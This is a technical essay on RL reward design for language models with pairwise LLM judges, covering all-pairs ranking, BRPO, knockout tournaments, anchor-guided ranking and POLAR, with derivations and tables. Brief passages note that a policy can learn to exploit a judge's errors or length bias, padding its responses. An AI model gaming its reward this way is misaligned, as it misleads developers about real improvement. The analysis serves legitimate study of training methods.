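Comparing every pair among eight rollouts produces 28 wins, an average of 3.5 per rollout. The average is the same whether the rollouts are all gibberish or all excellent explanations, and even if the judge guesses every verdict.

This constant also shows how all-pairs ranking is related to P3O. A rollout with $W_i$ wins has $m-1-W_i$ losses, so subtracting the average leaves half the difference between its wins and its losses. Let $v_{ij}$ be +1 if rollout $i$ beats rollout $j$ and −1 if it loses. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the group's update is

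$$\sum_i\Big(W_i-\frac{m-1}{2}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)=\frac12\sum_{i<j}v_{ij}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_j)\big)$$

Each term on the right is a P3O update that uses a verdict of +1 or −1 instead of the difference in rewards. All-pairs ranking therefore makes one such update for every pair in the group and weights them equally.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant average does not slow learning, but it leaves developers unable to use the reward for monitoring. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they watch the average reward to see whether the policy is still improving. With all-pairs ranking, the average stays the same throughout training, even if the policy deteriorates. It is also the same for every prompt, so developers cannot use it to find the prompts that the policy handles badly.

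Ties can lower the curve, but the drop may mean only that the rollouts have become harder to tell apart. Under ArenaRL's formula, neither response gets a win when their scores are equal. If seven of the 28 comparisons were tied, the average would fall from 3.5 wins to 2.6.

Developers therefore need a separate measure of progress. Wang and colleagues trained their policy entirely by comparing its own samples with one another, but used GPT-4o's responses to select the final version. They saved a copy of the policy every 100 steps, tested each copy against GPT-4o's responses on 500 prompts, and kept the one with the best result.

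### One rollout as the common opponent

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, so some schemes compare each rollout with only one member of the group. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes one scheme that compares every pair and another that compares each rollout only with a "pivot". In both schemes, the judge sees each pair in both orders and scores each response from 0 to 10.

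In the exhaustive scheme, a rollout's reward is the average of all the scores it receives, 14 in a group of eight. In the pivot scheme, the program picks one rollout at random as the pivot and pairs it with each of the others. The pivot's reward is still an average of 14 scores, but every other rollout gets only two, one for each order. If the errors in the scores are independent, the other rollouts' rewards have errors about 2.6 times as large as the pivot's.

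Aggarwal and colleagues call the pivot an anchor, but the program draws a new one from the current policy for each group, so it is an in-group reference that improves or declines with the policy. Unlike random pairing, this method compares all the other rollouts with the same response, so none benefits from being paired with a weaker one. Policies trained with the pivot did worse on all the paper's chat benchmarks than those trained by comparing every pair.

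With scores instead of wins, a rollout that clearly beats the pivot can earn more than one that barely does, and the average reward is no longer constant. For example, a judge might give two responses 4 and 5 early in training and 8 and 9 later. This rise would be evidence of improvement only if the judge applied the same standard throughout. Absolute scores are less dependable than pairwise comparisons, which is why pairwise judges are attractive.

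### BRPO's random reference

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a random member of the group as the common opponent, but keeps only the result of each comparison. The team at Alibaba developed its method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), to train a 32-billion-parameter model in creative writing, where no reference answer exists. The judge writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises both responses and then gives each a score from 0 to 10, with decimals. The algorithm has five steps.

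1. The policy generates a group of rollouts. The paper's example has 16.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each rollout in the group with the reference, once or several times.
4. A rollout gets +1 if its score is higher than the reference's in every vote, and −1 otherwise. This number is its advantage, with no subtraction of the mean and no division by the standard deviation.
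5. The program adds up the group's advantages and divides by the group size. If the result is above 0.6 or below −0.6, it drops the prompt from the batch.

Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but found it soon became too weak. They also argued that producing a consistent ranking from pairwise preferences would require an additional model to score single responses, but the RRC experiments later showed that counting wins is enough.

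BRPO gives a noisy estimate of the ranking that comparing all pairs would produce. A rollout that beats 80% of the group gets +1 with 80% of possible references and −1 with the rest, so its expected advantage is +0.6. In general, a rollout's expected advantage is twice its share of wins, minus one, so it rises linearly with its win count. In any single group, however, the reference only splits the other rollouts into those that beat it and those that lose to it. If the reference is the tenth-best of 16, the best and the ninth-best rollouts get the same advantage.

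The filter is needed because BRPO doesn't normalise its rewards. Suppose only one rollout in a group of 16 beats the reference. GRPO would give the winner +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, which sum to zero across the group. BRPO gives +1 to the winner and −1 to each of the other 15, which makes nearly all the rollouts less likely. Jia and colleagues were also concerned that an unusual reference could teach the policy to copy or avoid its superficial features.

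### Whether BRPO's advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues state that BRPO "achieves zero expectation for advantage" and so needs no normalisation. This reasoning works in an ideal case, because two rollouts from the same policy are equally likely to be the better one. A rollout should therefore beat a random reference half the time and have an expected advantage of zero.

The scoring rule breaks this symmetry because it treats everything short of a unanimous win as a loss. Let $u$ be the probability that neither response wins every vote. If the judge has no position bias, each response wins every vote with probability $(1-u)/2$, and the rollout's expected advantage is

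$$\mathbb{E}[R_i]=\frac{1-u}{2}-\frac{1+u}{2}=-u$$

Tied scores and split votes both count toward $u$. If a tenth of comparisons end in a tie, the expected advantage is −0.1. If two responses are equally good and the judge casts two independent random votes, the votes split half the time and the expected advantage is −0.5.

The reference itself also lowers the average. Jia and colleagues describe comparing it with every response in the group, and their formula sums over the whole group, which includes the reference. A response should tie with itself, and a tie earns −1. In a group of 16, this alone moves the mean to −0.06.

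The filter changes the mean again. The sum of 16 results of +1 or −1 is always even, so a threshold of 0.6 removes prompts whose results sum to 10 or more, or to −10 or less. If the reference counts as a loss, the filter keeps a prompt when 4 to 12 of the other 15 rollouts win. The table shows the effect in three simplified cases.

| Group of 16 | Mean advantage before the filter | Prompts removed | Mean advantage after the filter |
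| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear order, error-free judge, one vote | −0.06 | 44% | 0.00 |
| Equally good rollouts, random verdicts, one vote | −0.06 | 2% | −0.05 |
| Equally good rollouts, random verdicts, two votes | −0.53 | 46% | −0.37 |

In the first case, the filter happens to make the claim true because it removes slightly more of the groups with many losses. With two random votes, it only reduces the problem.

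The table also shows a more serious weakness. With one vote, the filter discards almost half of the prompts on which the judge can rank the rollouts perfectly, because a random reference is often near the top or bottom of the order. It keeps nearly all the prompts on which the judge is guessing, because random verdicts tend to balance. This matters for a judge like the one in the BRPO experiments, which agreed with the recorded preference on only 57.5% of pairs in a creative-writing test.

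A mean advantage below zero leaves the average gradient unchanged, because adding the same constant to every advantage is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. It does make individual updates noisier, and the constant no longer cancels exactly once the algorithm starts clipping. However, a version of Writing-Zero with two votes scored slightly higher than the version with one, so any extra noise did no visible harm.

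Requiring unanimous wins also changes what the policy learns. A rollout that wins 90% of single votes wins two in a row 81% of the time, while one that wins 50% does so only 25% of the time. The rule still favours better rollouts, but it treats a rollout that wins a slim majority of votes much like one that loses.

Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent verdicts should earn 0 instead of −1. That change would make their claim true for a judge without position bias, because wins and losses would be equally likely, and ties, split votes and the reference's comparison with itself would add nothing. Position bias could still shift the mean if the rollout always appeared in the same place. A judge that prefers the first response 60% of the time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on their writing data, would give rollouts shown first a mean reward of +0.2. During training, their own judge settled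 at preferring the first response about 50% of the time.

BRPO's average reward cannot show progress either, because at best it stays near zero. Jia and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to score single responses and used it to track the policy's improvement.

### Knockout tournaments

In a knockout tournament, a rollout's opponents depend on how far it advances. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this format to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write research reports. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria. A 72-billion-parameter judge then applied the rubric to eight rollouts as follows.

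1. The program shuffles the rollouts and divides them into small groups of either two or four.
2. The judge reads all the reports in a small group and selects the best one of two, or the best two of four.
3. Each selected rollout earns one point and advances to the next round. The others drop out.
4. The rounds continue until one rollout remains, or two if the small groups have four members.
5. The program repeats the tournament up to eight times with new draws, adds up the points and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is about 1.

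The final reward adds 1 for correct formatting, and GRPO then computes the advantages as usual. A badly formatted rollout that ranks first in its group therefore gets about the same reward as a correctly formatted one that ranks last. In the main RRC experiments (eight rollouts and $\alpha=0.1$), by contrast, correct formatting adds more to the reward than any possible number of wins.

With eight rollouts in groups of two, a single tournament takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but the result depends heavily on the draw. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the second-best rollout has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring no points. Repeating the tournament with new draws averages out this luck.

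Even when repeated, a knockout is not equivalent to all-pairs ranking. The following table gives the expected points in an eight-sample knockout with an error-free judge, and the advantages GRPO would compute from them.

| Rank | Expected points per tournament | Advantage from a knockout | Advantage from all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | +2.32 | +1.53 |
| 2 | 1.43 | +0.60 | +1.09 |
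| 3 | 1.00 | +0.14 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.69 | −0.21 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −0.80 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −1.53 |

The knockout gives much more credit to the best rollout and makes smaller distinctions among the weak ones. This suits a group with one outstanding rollout. If the top three are almost equally good, the knockout exaggerates the leader's advantage more than all-pairs ranking does. Designers could adjust this by awarding different points in different rounds, but Yang and colleagues gave one point for every win to keep the method simple.

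In this format, each tournament awards seven points, so the average before rescaling is always 0.875 per rollout. After rescaling, the average varies slightly with the spread of the points, but not with the quality of the reports. Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve cannot reliably show whether training has converged. They used it only to check that the reward calculation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark of research tasks.

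*ArenaRL* examines five tournament formats, including knockouts, to find the best compromise between compute and accuracy. It treats the round robin as the "gold standard" and measures how closely the formats that need less compute reproduce its ranking. This is a sensible test of whether a format orders the samples correctly, but two formats that agree on the order can still produce very different advantages if the program computes rewards from points instead of final ranks.

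### Opponents at the policy's own level

In all these schemes, the opponents improve along with the policy, which is the main benefit of self-comparison. A comparison is most informative about a rollout when either side could win. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising a response's quality by 0.1 points increases its chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 52.5%. Against an opponent 4 points weaker, the same improvement increases the chance only from 98.20% to 98.37%, about one-fifteenth as much.

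Rollouts from the same policy automatically provide opponents of similar strength. Early in training, a weak policy's rollouts compete with other weak rollouts, so some of them win and the policy learns what distinguishes them. Later, its stronger rollouts compete with equally strong ones. The difficulty also adapts to how well the policy handles each prompt. Developers do not have to find or generate reference answers, which is especially useful in creative writing.

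All-pairs ranking is the most dependable way to match comparisons to the policy's level, because it compares each rollout with all the others in its group. A single random reference matches that level only on average. In any particular group, the reference may be so good that nearly all the other responses lose to it, or so bad that nearly all of them beat it.

### Winners among near-identical responses

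The drawback of self-comparison is that one response has to rank highest even when all of them are practically the same. Under the RRC algorithm, eight paraphrases of the same vaccine explanation get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, just as eight responses of very different quality would.

Majority voting does not prevent this. If two explanations are equally good and each of eight votes is a coin flip, the result is a 4–4 tie 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues' algorithm does not record such a tie when it builds the order. It ranks whichever explanation comes first in its list above the other, unless other verdicts have already settled their order.

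Random verdicts add noise that makes training less efficient, but their effects cancel out over many prompts because a phrase that wins in one group will lose in another. A judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference does more harm. If it favours the longer of two equally good responses, all-pairs ranking sorts the eight explanations by length, and GRPO gives the longest an advantage of +1.53 and the shortest −1.53. The policy then learns to write longer explanations even though they are no better.

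The Writing-Zero experiments suggest that a pairwise judge's small preferences need not add up to a large bias. After training with BRPO, the model's responses had an average length of 1,292, including 58 of unnecessary self-justification. The same base model trained with GRPO and a discriminative reward model averaged 1,872 and 417. Because the two runs used different reward models as well as different algorithms, the result does not show that self-comparison itself protects against padding.

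Groups of near-identical samples probably become more common as training proceeds. Yang and colleagues suggest that early groups contain obvious failures, such as reports that miss the task, while samples in later groups differ mainly in finer points such as coverage and use of evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues note that in mathematics, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can similarly make a model converge on a single way of solving a problem. If the judge cannot reliably detect the finer differences, a growing share of each update will come from noise or bias as the policy reaches its best level.

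Designers could reduce the problem by changing both how they count wins and how they normalise rewards. With eight equally good rollouts and one random verdict per pair, win counts have a standard deviation of about 1.32, compared with 2.29 for a strict order. If the judge instead votes eight times on each pair, and each rollout's score adds up the fractions of votes it wins, the standard deviation falls to about 0.47, a fifth of what a genuine ranking would produce. GRPO would undo this improvement by dividing by the smaller standard deviation, so designers would also have to remove that division or divide by a fixed constant.

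## Ranking a policy's samples against fixed anchors

In anchor-guided ranking (AGR), the judge compares each rollout with responses that developers generated before training, and the reward depends on how many of them the rollout beats. Rollouts are not ranked against one another, so they can all receive the maximum reward if they are excellent, or none if they are poor.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues present AGR alongside self-competitive ranking in the RRC paper. The first step happens once, and the others repeat throughout training.

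1. A reference policy generates $n$ responses to every training prompt. These are the anchors. The main experiments use eight per prompt, which took about an hour to generate on 16 GPUs.
2. The current policy generates $m$ rollouts for a prompt, also eight in the main experiments.
3. The judge compares every rollout with every anchor, 64 pairs in all. The program randomly decides which response the judge sees as A.
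4. The program counts each rollout's wins and multiplies the count by $\alpha$.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual.

With $\alpha=0.1$, a vaccine explanation that beats six of its eight anchors earns 0.6.

The judge never compares two rollouts directly. AGR ranks one above another because it beat more anchors, which relies on the judge being reasonably consistent. If the judge prefers the first rollout to an anchor and that anchor to the second rollout, it should also prefer the first rollout to the second. The benefit is that win counts can't form cycles, though they often tie.

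In the voting version, a rollout beats an anchor if it gets at least half of the eight votes, so a 4–4 split counts as a win. If the two are equally good and every vote is a coin flip, the rollout wins 64% of the time. This rule inflates the win counts but, unlike the tie rule in all-pairs ranking, it doesn't favor one rollout over another that is equally good.

### The share of wins as an estimate

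Dividing a rollout's wins by $n$ gives its share of wins. If the anchors are independent samples from the reference policy, this share is an unbiased estimate of

$$p(o)=P_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(o\succ a\mid x)$$

which is the probability that the judge prefers the rollout to a random response from the reference policy. The estimate's standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

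With eight anchors, the standard error of a rollout's win rate is 0.18 if its true probability of winning is 50%. Such a rollout wins three, four or five comparisons 71% of the time. The error is smaller for very good and very bad rollouts, at 0.11 for a true probability of 90%. Halving the error requires four times as many anchors.

The same quantity can come from a discriminative reward model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) scores a set of reference-policy responses to each prompt before training. A new response's reward is the proportion of them that score no higher than it does. The paper's algorithm, QRPO, fits the policy's probabilities to a target calculated from this proportion, rather than using GRPO.

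If the new response also comes from the reference policy, its true reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the original scores. The same holds for AGR with an error-free judge, so when training starts from the reference policy, the rollouts' true win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

The average therefore provides information that all-pairs ranking cannot. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the judge prefers the policy's responses to the reference policy's 80% of the time. Developers can track this figure during training and see on which prompts the policy has improved least. It measures improvement over the reference policy, not absolute quality, and it also rises if the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. GRPO subtracts the average from every reward, so it does not affect the update.

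### One set of anchors for the whole group

The standard error of 0.18 overstates the uncertainty about which of two rollouts is better. All the rollouts in a group are compared with the same anchors, so if those anchors are unusually strong, every rollout's win count tends to fall. GRPO removes this shared part of the error.

Suppose one rollout beats 60% of the reference policy's responses and another beats 40%. If the program drew eight new anchors for each rollout, the weaker one would win more comparisons 14% of the time, even with an error-free judge. With shared anchors this cannot happen, because the stronger rollout beats every anchor that the weaker one beats. They can still tie, which happens 17% of the time, when none of the eight anchors falls between them in quality.

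AGR thus preserves order in a weaker sense than Wang and colleagues require. With an error-free judge, a better rollout never gets a lower reward than a worse one, but the two rewards may be equal. They differ by $\alpha$ times the number of anchors whose quality falls between that of the two rollouts. In all-pairs ranking, the difference depends on how many other rollouts fall between them.

Wang and colleagues describe the anchors as defining a shared quality scale. The scale is uneven because most anchors fall where the reference policy produces most of its responses, and few fall among the exceptionally good ones. Two excellent rollouts can therefore be far apart in quality with no anchor between them. The anchors also stay the same whenever training returns to the prompt, so an unlucky gap persists. Self-comparison draws new opponents each time, so the effects of an unlucky draw average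 out.

Shared anchors partly solve the problem of near-identical rollouts. Suppose the best of eight paraphrased vaccine explanations beats 52% of the reference policy's responses and the worst beats 50%. With an error-free judge and eight anchors drawn from that policy, there is an 85% chance that no anchor ranks between the best and worst explanations. All eight explanations then beat the same number of anchors, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. All-pairs ranking would give them advantages ranging from +1.53 for the best to −1.53 for the worst.

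In the remaining 15% of cases, an anchor falls among the paraphrases. If four of them beat it and four lose to it, GRPO turns a difference of one win into advantages of +1 and −1. If the judge's choices in close comparisons are random, equally good rollouts also get different win counts, and GRPO enlarges those differences in the same way.

### Order and gaps in a group of four

In this example, four rollouts have qualities of 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 0.2, so three are good and one is poor. The anchors have qualities of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. An error-free judge produces the following results.

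| Quality | Advantage from true quality | Wins over other rollouts | Advantage from self-comparison | Wins over anchors | Advantage from anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | +0.80 | 3 | +1.34 | 4 | +0.58 |
| 1.8 | +0.52 | 2 | +0.45 | 4 | +0.58 |
| 1.7 | +0.38 | 1 | −0.45 | 4 | +0.58 |
| 0.2 | −1.71 | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.73 |

Self-comparison preserves the order of the rollouts but discards how much they differ in quality. It therefore makes the third rollout less likely, although that rollout is nearly as good as the best one and far better than the worst. Comparison with the anchors captures this large difference and reinforces all three good rollouts, but it doesn't distinguish among them, so the policy doesn't learn what makes the best rollout better than the third.

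The advantages computed from the anchors are closer to the true ones in this example, but that depends on where the anchors fall. If the anchor at 0 were at 1.9 instead, the rollouts would have 4, 3, 3 and 0 wins and advantages of +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. The best rollout would then have a higher advantage than the second and third, and the gap between the third and fourth would remain.

With a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two schemes almost agree. The expected numbers of wins over the anchors give advantages of +0.77, +0.54, +0.41 and −1.72. Self-comparison gives +0.82, +0.52, +0.37 and −1.71. Both are within 0.04 of the true values. The approximation that turned expected wins into margins for self-comparison explains why. Writing $\bar a$ for the anchors' average quality,

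$$\mathbb E[W_i]\approx\frac n2+\frac n4\,(q_i-\bar a)$$

The anchors enter this formula only through $\bar a$, which is the same for every rollout, so GRPO cancels it. As long as the rollouts and anchors are close enough in quality for the approximation to hold, the choice of opponents has little effect on the average advantage.

The contrast in the table therefore comes from a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair, however close the two responses are. Judges that reason before answering can be nearly this consistent, as GPT-4o was on RewardBench, although a consistent judge can still be wrong.

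### How many anchors are enough

More anchors make the estimates more precise and leave fewer ties. If two rollouts and $n$ anchors all come from the same policy, an error-free judge gives the rollouts equal win counts only when no anchor ranks between them, which happens with probability $2/(n+2)$.

| Anchors | Standard error at 50% | Pairs of rollouts that tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
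| 4 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 256 | 0.03 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues tested different numbers of anchors with their 3-billion-parameter judge, using groups of 8 and 16 rollouts. Performance improved substantially with the first 8 to 16 anchors, then levelled off, and was flat or slightly worse at 256.

They suggest that such a large set of anchors is hard to keep diverse, so many comparisons become redundant. Redundancy could explain the plateau, but a plateau would appear even without it, since going from 8 anchors to 16 separates another 9% of pairs and going from 16 to 256 separates only another 10%. Redundancy doesn't explain the decline, because redundant comparisons waste compute but don't remove information.

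Wins may be outweighing the format reward, as they do when $\alpha$ is large. At $\alpha=0.1$, eight anchors can add at most 0.8 to the reward, but 256 anchors can add 25.6, as much as eight anchors could at $\alpha=3.2$. This explanation holds only if the runs included the format reward and kept $\alpha$ at 0.1. Using the share of wins instead of the count would prevent the problem.

A very fine scale may also bring back the competition between near-identical rollouts. The eight paraphrases all tie with one another 85% of the time when there are eight anchors, but would do so less than 1% of the time with 256, and GRPO would amplify any small differences between them. The decline was also small enough that it could be due to chance.

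In the QRPO experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that using more reference responses to estimate the reward steadily improved performance when the reference policy had generated the training responses, but one to three were enough when a stronger model had generated them. A stronger model's responses score above nearly all the reference policy's, so another reference response rarely changes the estimate. Additional anchors are likewise most useful when they are close in quality to the rollouts.

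### Where the anchors come from

Samples from the reference policy meet this condition at the start of training, when the reference policy and the policy are the same model or nearly so. A developer can generate as many of these samples as the budget allows, without human work or access to another model. Wang and colleagues chose them over samples from the current policy mainly because they expected a fixed standard to make training more stable. The match in quality is temporary because the policy improves during training while the anchors stay the same.

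Research on evaluation supports choosing anchors of medium strength. Many benchmarks rank language models by comparing each one's answers with those of a single anchor model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They compared each resulting ranking with the ranking obtained by comparing every pair of models, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor, with a $\tau$ of 0.957. The strongest model, o3, was the worst at 0.818, and the weak Llama 4 Maverick was nearly as bad at 0.827.

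The strongest model, o3, made a poor anchor because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Only 45% of comparisons against o3 distinguished between two models, while the highest share for any anchor was 61%. Adding randomly chosen anchors improved the ranking, but less than avoiding a bad first choice did. A single random anchor averaged 0.92, compared with 0.82 for o3.

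These experiments ranked whole models over hundreds of prompts, whereas AGR ranks one model's rollouts on a single prompt, but the arithmetic is similar. In a group of eight rollouts, an anchor that four of them beat separates 16 of the 28 pairs, an anchor that one beats separates seven, and an anchor that all eight beat separates none. Several anchors spread across the rollouts' range of quality would therefore be more useful than several of the same quality.

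If the anchors are a stronger model's answers, many rollouts may not beat any of them. A rollout with an independent 5% chance of beating each of eight such answers has a 66% chance of winning no comparison. Most of the group would then tie at zero, and the policy would learn only from its rare successes. Anchors from several models of different strengths could cover a wider range, but this requires running all those models on every training prompt.

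Human answers can set a higher standard than any available model, and some datasets already include them. Writing new ones is expensive, so a prompt will often have only one. With a single anchor and a single verdict, a rollout's win count is either 0 or 1, and GRPO can only divide the group into winners and losers. Pairwise-RL gets a finer reward from its single ground-truth answer by using the judge's probability. Counting individual votes would also give a finer reward.

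### Subtracting the scores of baseline responses

Shortly before ranking-based rewards appeared, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used precomputed responses in a different way. They sampled up to five baseline responses per prompt from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and scored them with a discriminative reward model. During PPO training, they subtracted the average baseline score from each rollout's score:

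$$r_i^{\mathrm{contrastive}}=r_i-b(x),\qquad b(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j^{\mathrm{base}})$$

This subtraction can help PPO by removing the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores, which the critic otherwise has to learn. Subtraction alone acted like a lower learning rate, so the researchers also multiplied the difference by a running factor to restore the rewards' original scale. That factor depends on the average raw score, so it brings back some of the sensitivity to offsets.

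Shen and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters. On prompts that tested harmlessness, human-assisted evaluation favoured the contrastive policy over ordinary PPO 32% of the time and ordinary PPO 15% of the time, with ties on the rest. Reward tended to rise most on prompts where the original model's responses had scored poorly. More baseline responses seemed to help, though the improvement could be due to chance. On 500 dialogue prompts, an independent reward model rated the contrastive policy's response above ordinary PPO's 49.2% of the time with one baseline response, 52.4% with three and 54.4% with five. The difference between the first and last figures is less than twice its standard error.

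In GRPO the same subtraction has no effect, because the normalisation cancels any amount that all the rewards in a group share. AGR's anchors do not cancel, because they enter the reward through verdicts, which can differ between rollouts. For example, an anchor of quality 1.0 adds one win to a rollout of quality 1.2 and nothing to one of quality 0.8, so subtracting the group's mean does not remove the anchor's contribution.

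### Scoring closeness to a reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, a family of reward models that also evaluate each rollout against a response from outside the group. A POLAR model takes the prompt, a reference response and the rollout as input, and outputs a single score for how closely the rollout matches the reference.

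The model learns this in two stages. In the first, it reads three continuations of the same text, two from one language model and one from another. A Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score a pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This stage needs no human labels, and the 7-billion-parameter version used about 3.6 trillion tokens of such data. In the second stage, people rank three responses to a prompt. With the best response as the reference, the model learns to score the second-best higher than the worst.

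Counting wins rewards a rollout for being better than an anchor, whereas POLAR rewards it for being similar to a reference. A vaccine explanation that improves on the reference by taking a different approach would win its comparison under AGR but could lose points under POLAR. A mediocre anchor is useful for counting wins because it separates good rollouts from bad ones, but a mediocre reference would pull a POLAR-trained policy towards mediocrity. Dou and colleagues therefore took their references from strong models, choosing at random among GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 for each of 1.25 million prompts.

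POLAR's score is also continuous, so one reference is enough to rank a group. Dou and colleagues expect that using several references per prompt would make the reward less variable, especially on open-ended tasks. In early tests, they found that a reference written for a different prompt with a similar line of reasoning could still help the model recognise correct responses, so developers would need fewer references.

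Under PPO, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, while a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters raised it to 49.6%. An ablation with another policy, InternLM3-8B, separates the effect of the references from that of the first training stage. The policy started at 56.5%. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings raised its score to 59.7%. Adding references raised it to 60.8%, and then adding the first training stage raised it to 63.2%. The references therefore accounted for about one point of the gain. Imitating the references does not explain the improvement, because fine-tuning the policy directly on them left it at 56.4%.

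## Does a fixed anchor make training more stable?

In the RRC experiments, AGR generally matched or slightly outperformed self-competitive ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stability of fixed anchors. They support this explanation with a proof that compares two versions of AGR, one with anchors from the current policy and one with anchors from the reference policy.

1. If the anchors come from the current policy, a given response earns less as the policy improves, because its opponents get stronger.
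2. The gradient of the average reward therefore contains an extra "baseline drift term", which comes from the change in the opponents.
3. The moving target makes the gradient noisier and training less stable.
4. Anchors from the reference policy remove the drift term and give training a fixed target.

All-pairs ranking also takes its opponents from the current policy, so the argument applies to it as well.

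### Rewards that fall as opponents improve

A response's reward falls when its opponents improve, but GRPO removes most of the effect. Suppose the four vaccine explanations, with qualities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, first face opponents of quality 0 and later opponents of quality 1. The expected results with a Bradley–Terry judge are as follows.

| Quality | Wins against quality 0 | Advantage | Wins against quality 1 | Advantage |
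| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | +1.23 | 73% | +1.41 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.59 | 50% | +0.41 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.41 | 27% | −0.59 |
| −1 | 27% | −1.41 | 12% | −1.23 |

Against stronger opponents, every explanation's win rate falls by 15 to 23 percentage points, but no advantage changes by more than 0.18, because GRPO cancels the part of the drop that all the rollouts share. The remaining change is arguably useful, since it widens the gap between the two best explanations and narrows the gap between the two worst.

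Even with fixed anchors, a response's advantage changes as the policy improves. If a response beats 60% of the anchors, its advantage is positive when the group averages 50% and negative once the average reaches 80%, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. With self-comparison, the response's reward itself falls as the policy's other samples get better. Under either method, a response that was once exceptional stops receiving a positive advantage when the policy routinely produces equally good ones.

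*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyses how GRPO's objective depends on the current policy when the reward function is fixed. In a group of two, a response's expected advantage depends only on how often it outscores another response from the same policy. In very large groups, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards, which also changes during training. What GRPO optimises can therefore change during training even if the reward function stays the same.

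### The drift term cancels the improvement term

Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that the judge prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. If the program samples $n$ anchors from the current policy, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\alpha n\,P(\pi_\theta\succ\pi_\theta)=\frac{\alpha n}{2}$$

The second equality holds if the judge always names a winner and the program randomises the order of the two responses. Two responses from the same policy are then equally likely to win. The average reward is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero.

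Wang and colleagues split this gradient into two terms. The improvement term comes from changing the rollouts while the opponents stay fixed, and the drift term comes from changing the opponents while the rollouts stay fixed. Because the two add up to zero, each is exactly the negative of the other:

$$\underbrace{\alpha n\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[o\succ a]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]}_{\text{improvement}}+\underbrace{\alpha n\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[o\succ a]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]}_{\text{drift}}=0$$

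Here $o$ is a rollout, $a$ is an anchor, and $\mathbf 1[o\succ a]$ is 1 if the rollout wins and 0 if it loses.

For example, suppose a policy can write only a good vaccine explanation or a bad one, and the judge always prefers the good one. If the share of good explanations rises by one percentage point, the rollouts' win rate rises by half a point when only the rollouts improve and falls by half a point when only the anchors do. If both shares rise by the same amount, the win rate stays the same.

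The drift term also points in the opposite direction from the one described by Wang and colleagues, who write that each update improves the anchors as well as the rollouts. The gradient points towards higher reward, and a policy can raise its reward by being compared with weaker anchors, so the drift term in the formula makes an anchor more likely when it loses. An algorithm that followed the full gradient would push the same policy towards both good rollouts and bad anchors, and on average it would learn nothing.

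Policies trained with self-competitive ranking improved in the RRC experiments, so their training algorithm cannot have followed the full gradient. GRPO treats rewards as constants and differentiates only the log-probabilities of the rollouts, so its gradient omits the drift term.

What GRPO follows is a self-play update, in which the policy learns to beat a frozen copy of itself. Leaving out the KL penalty, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write its direction as

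$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi_\theta,\;a\sim \mathrm{SG}[\pi_\theta]}\big[P(o\succ a)\big]$$

The stop-gradient operator SG holds the opponents' distribution constant when the gradient is computed. All-pairs ranking still changes the opponents' probabilities, because each opponent is also a rollout, but it makes losing responses less likely, whereas the drift term would make them more likely.

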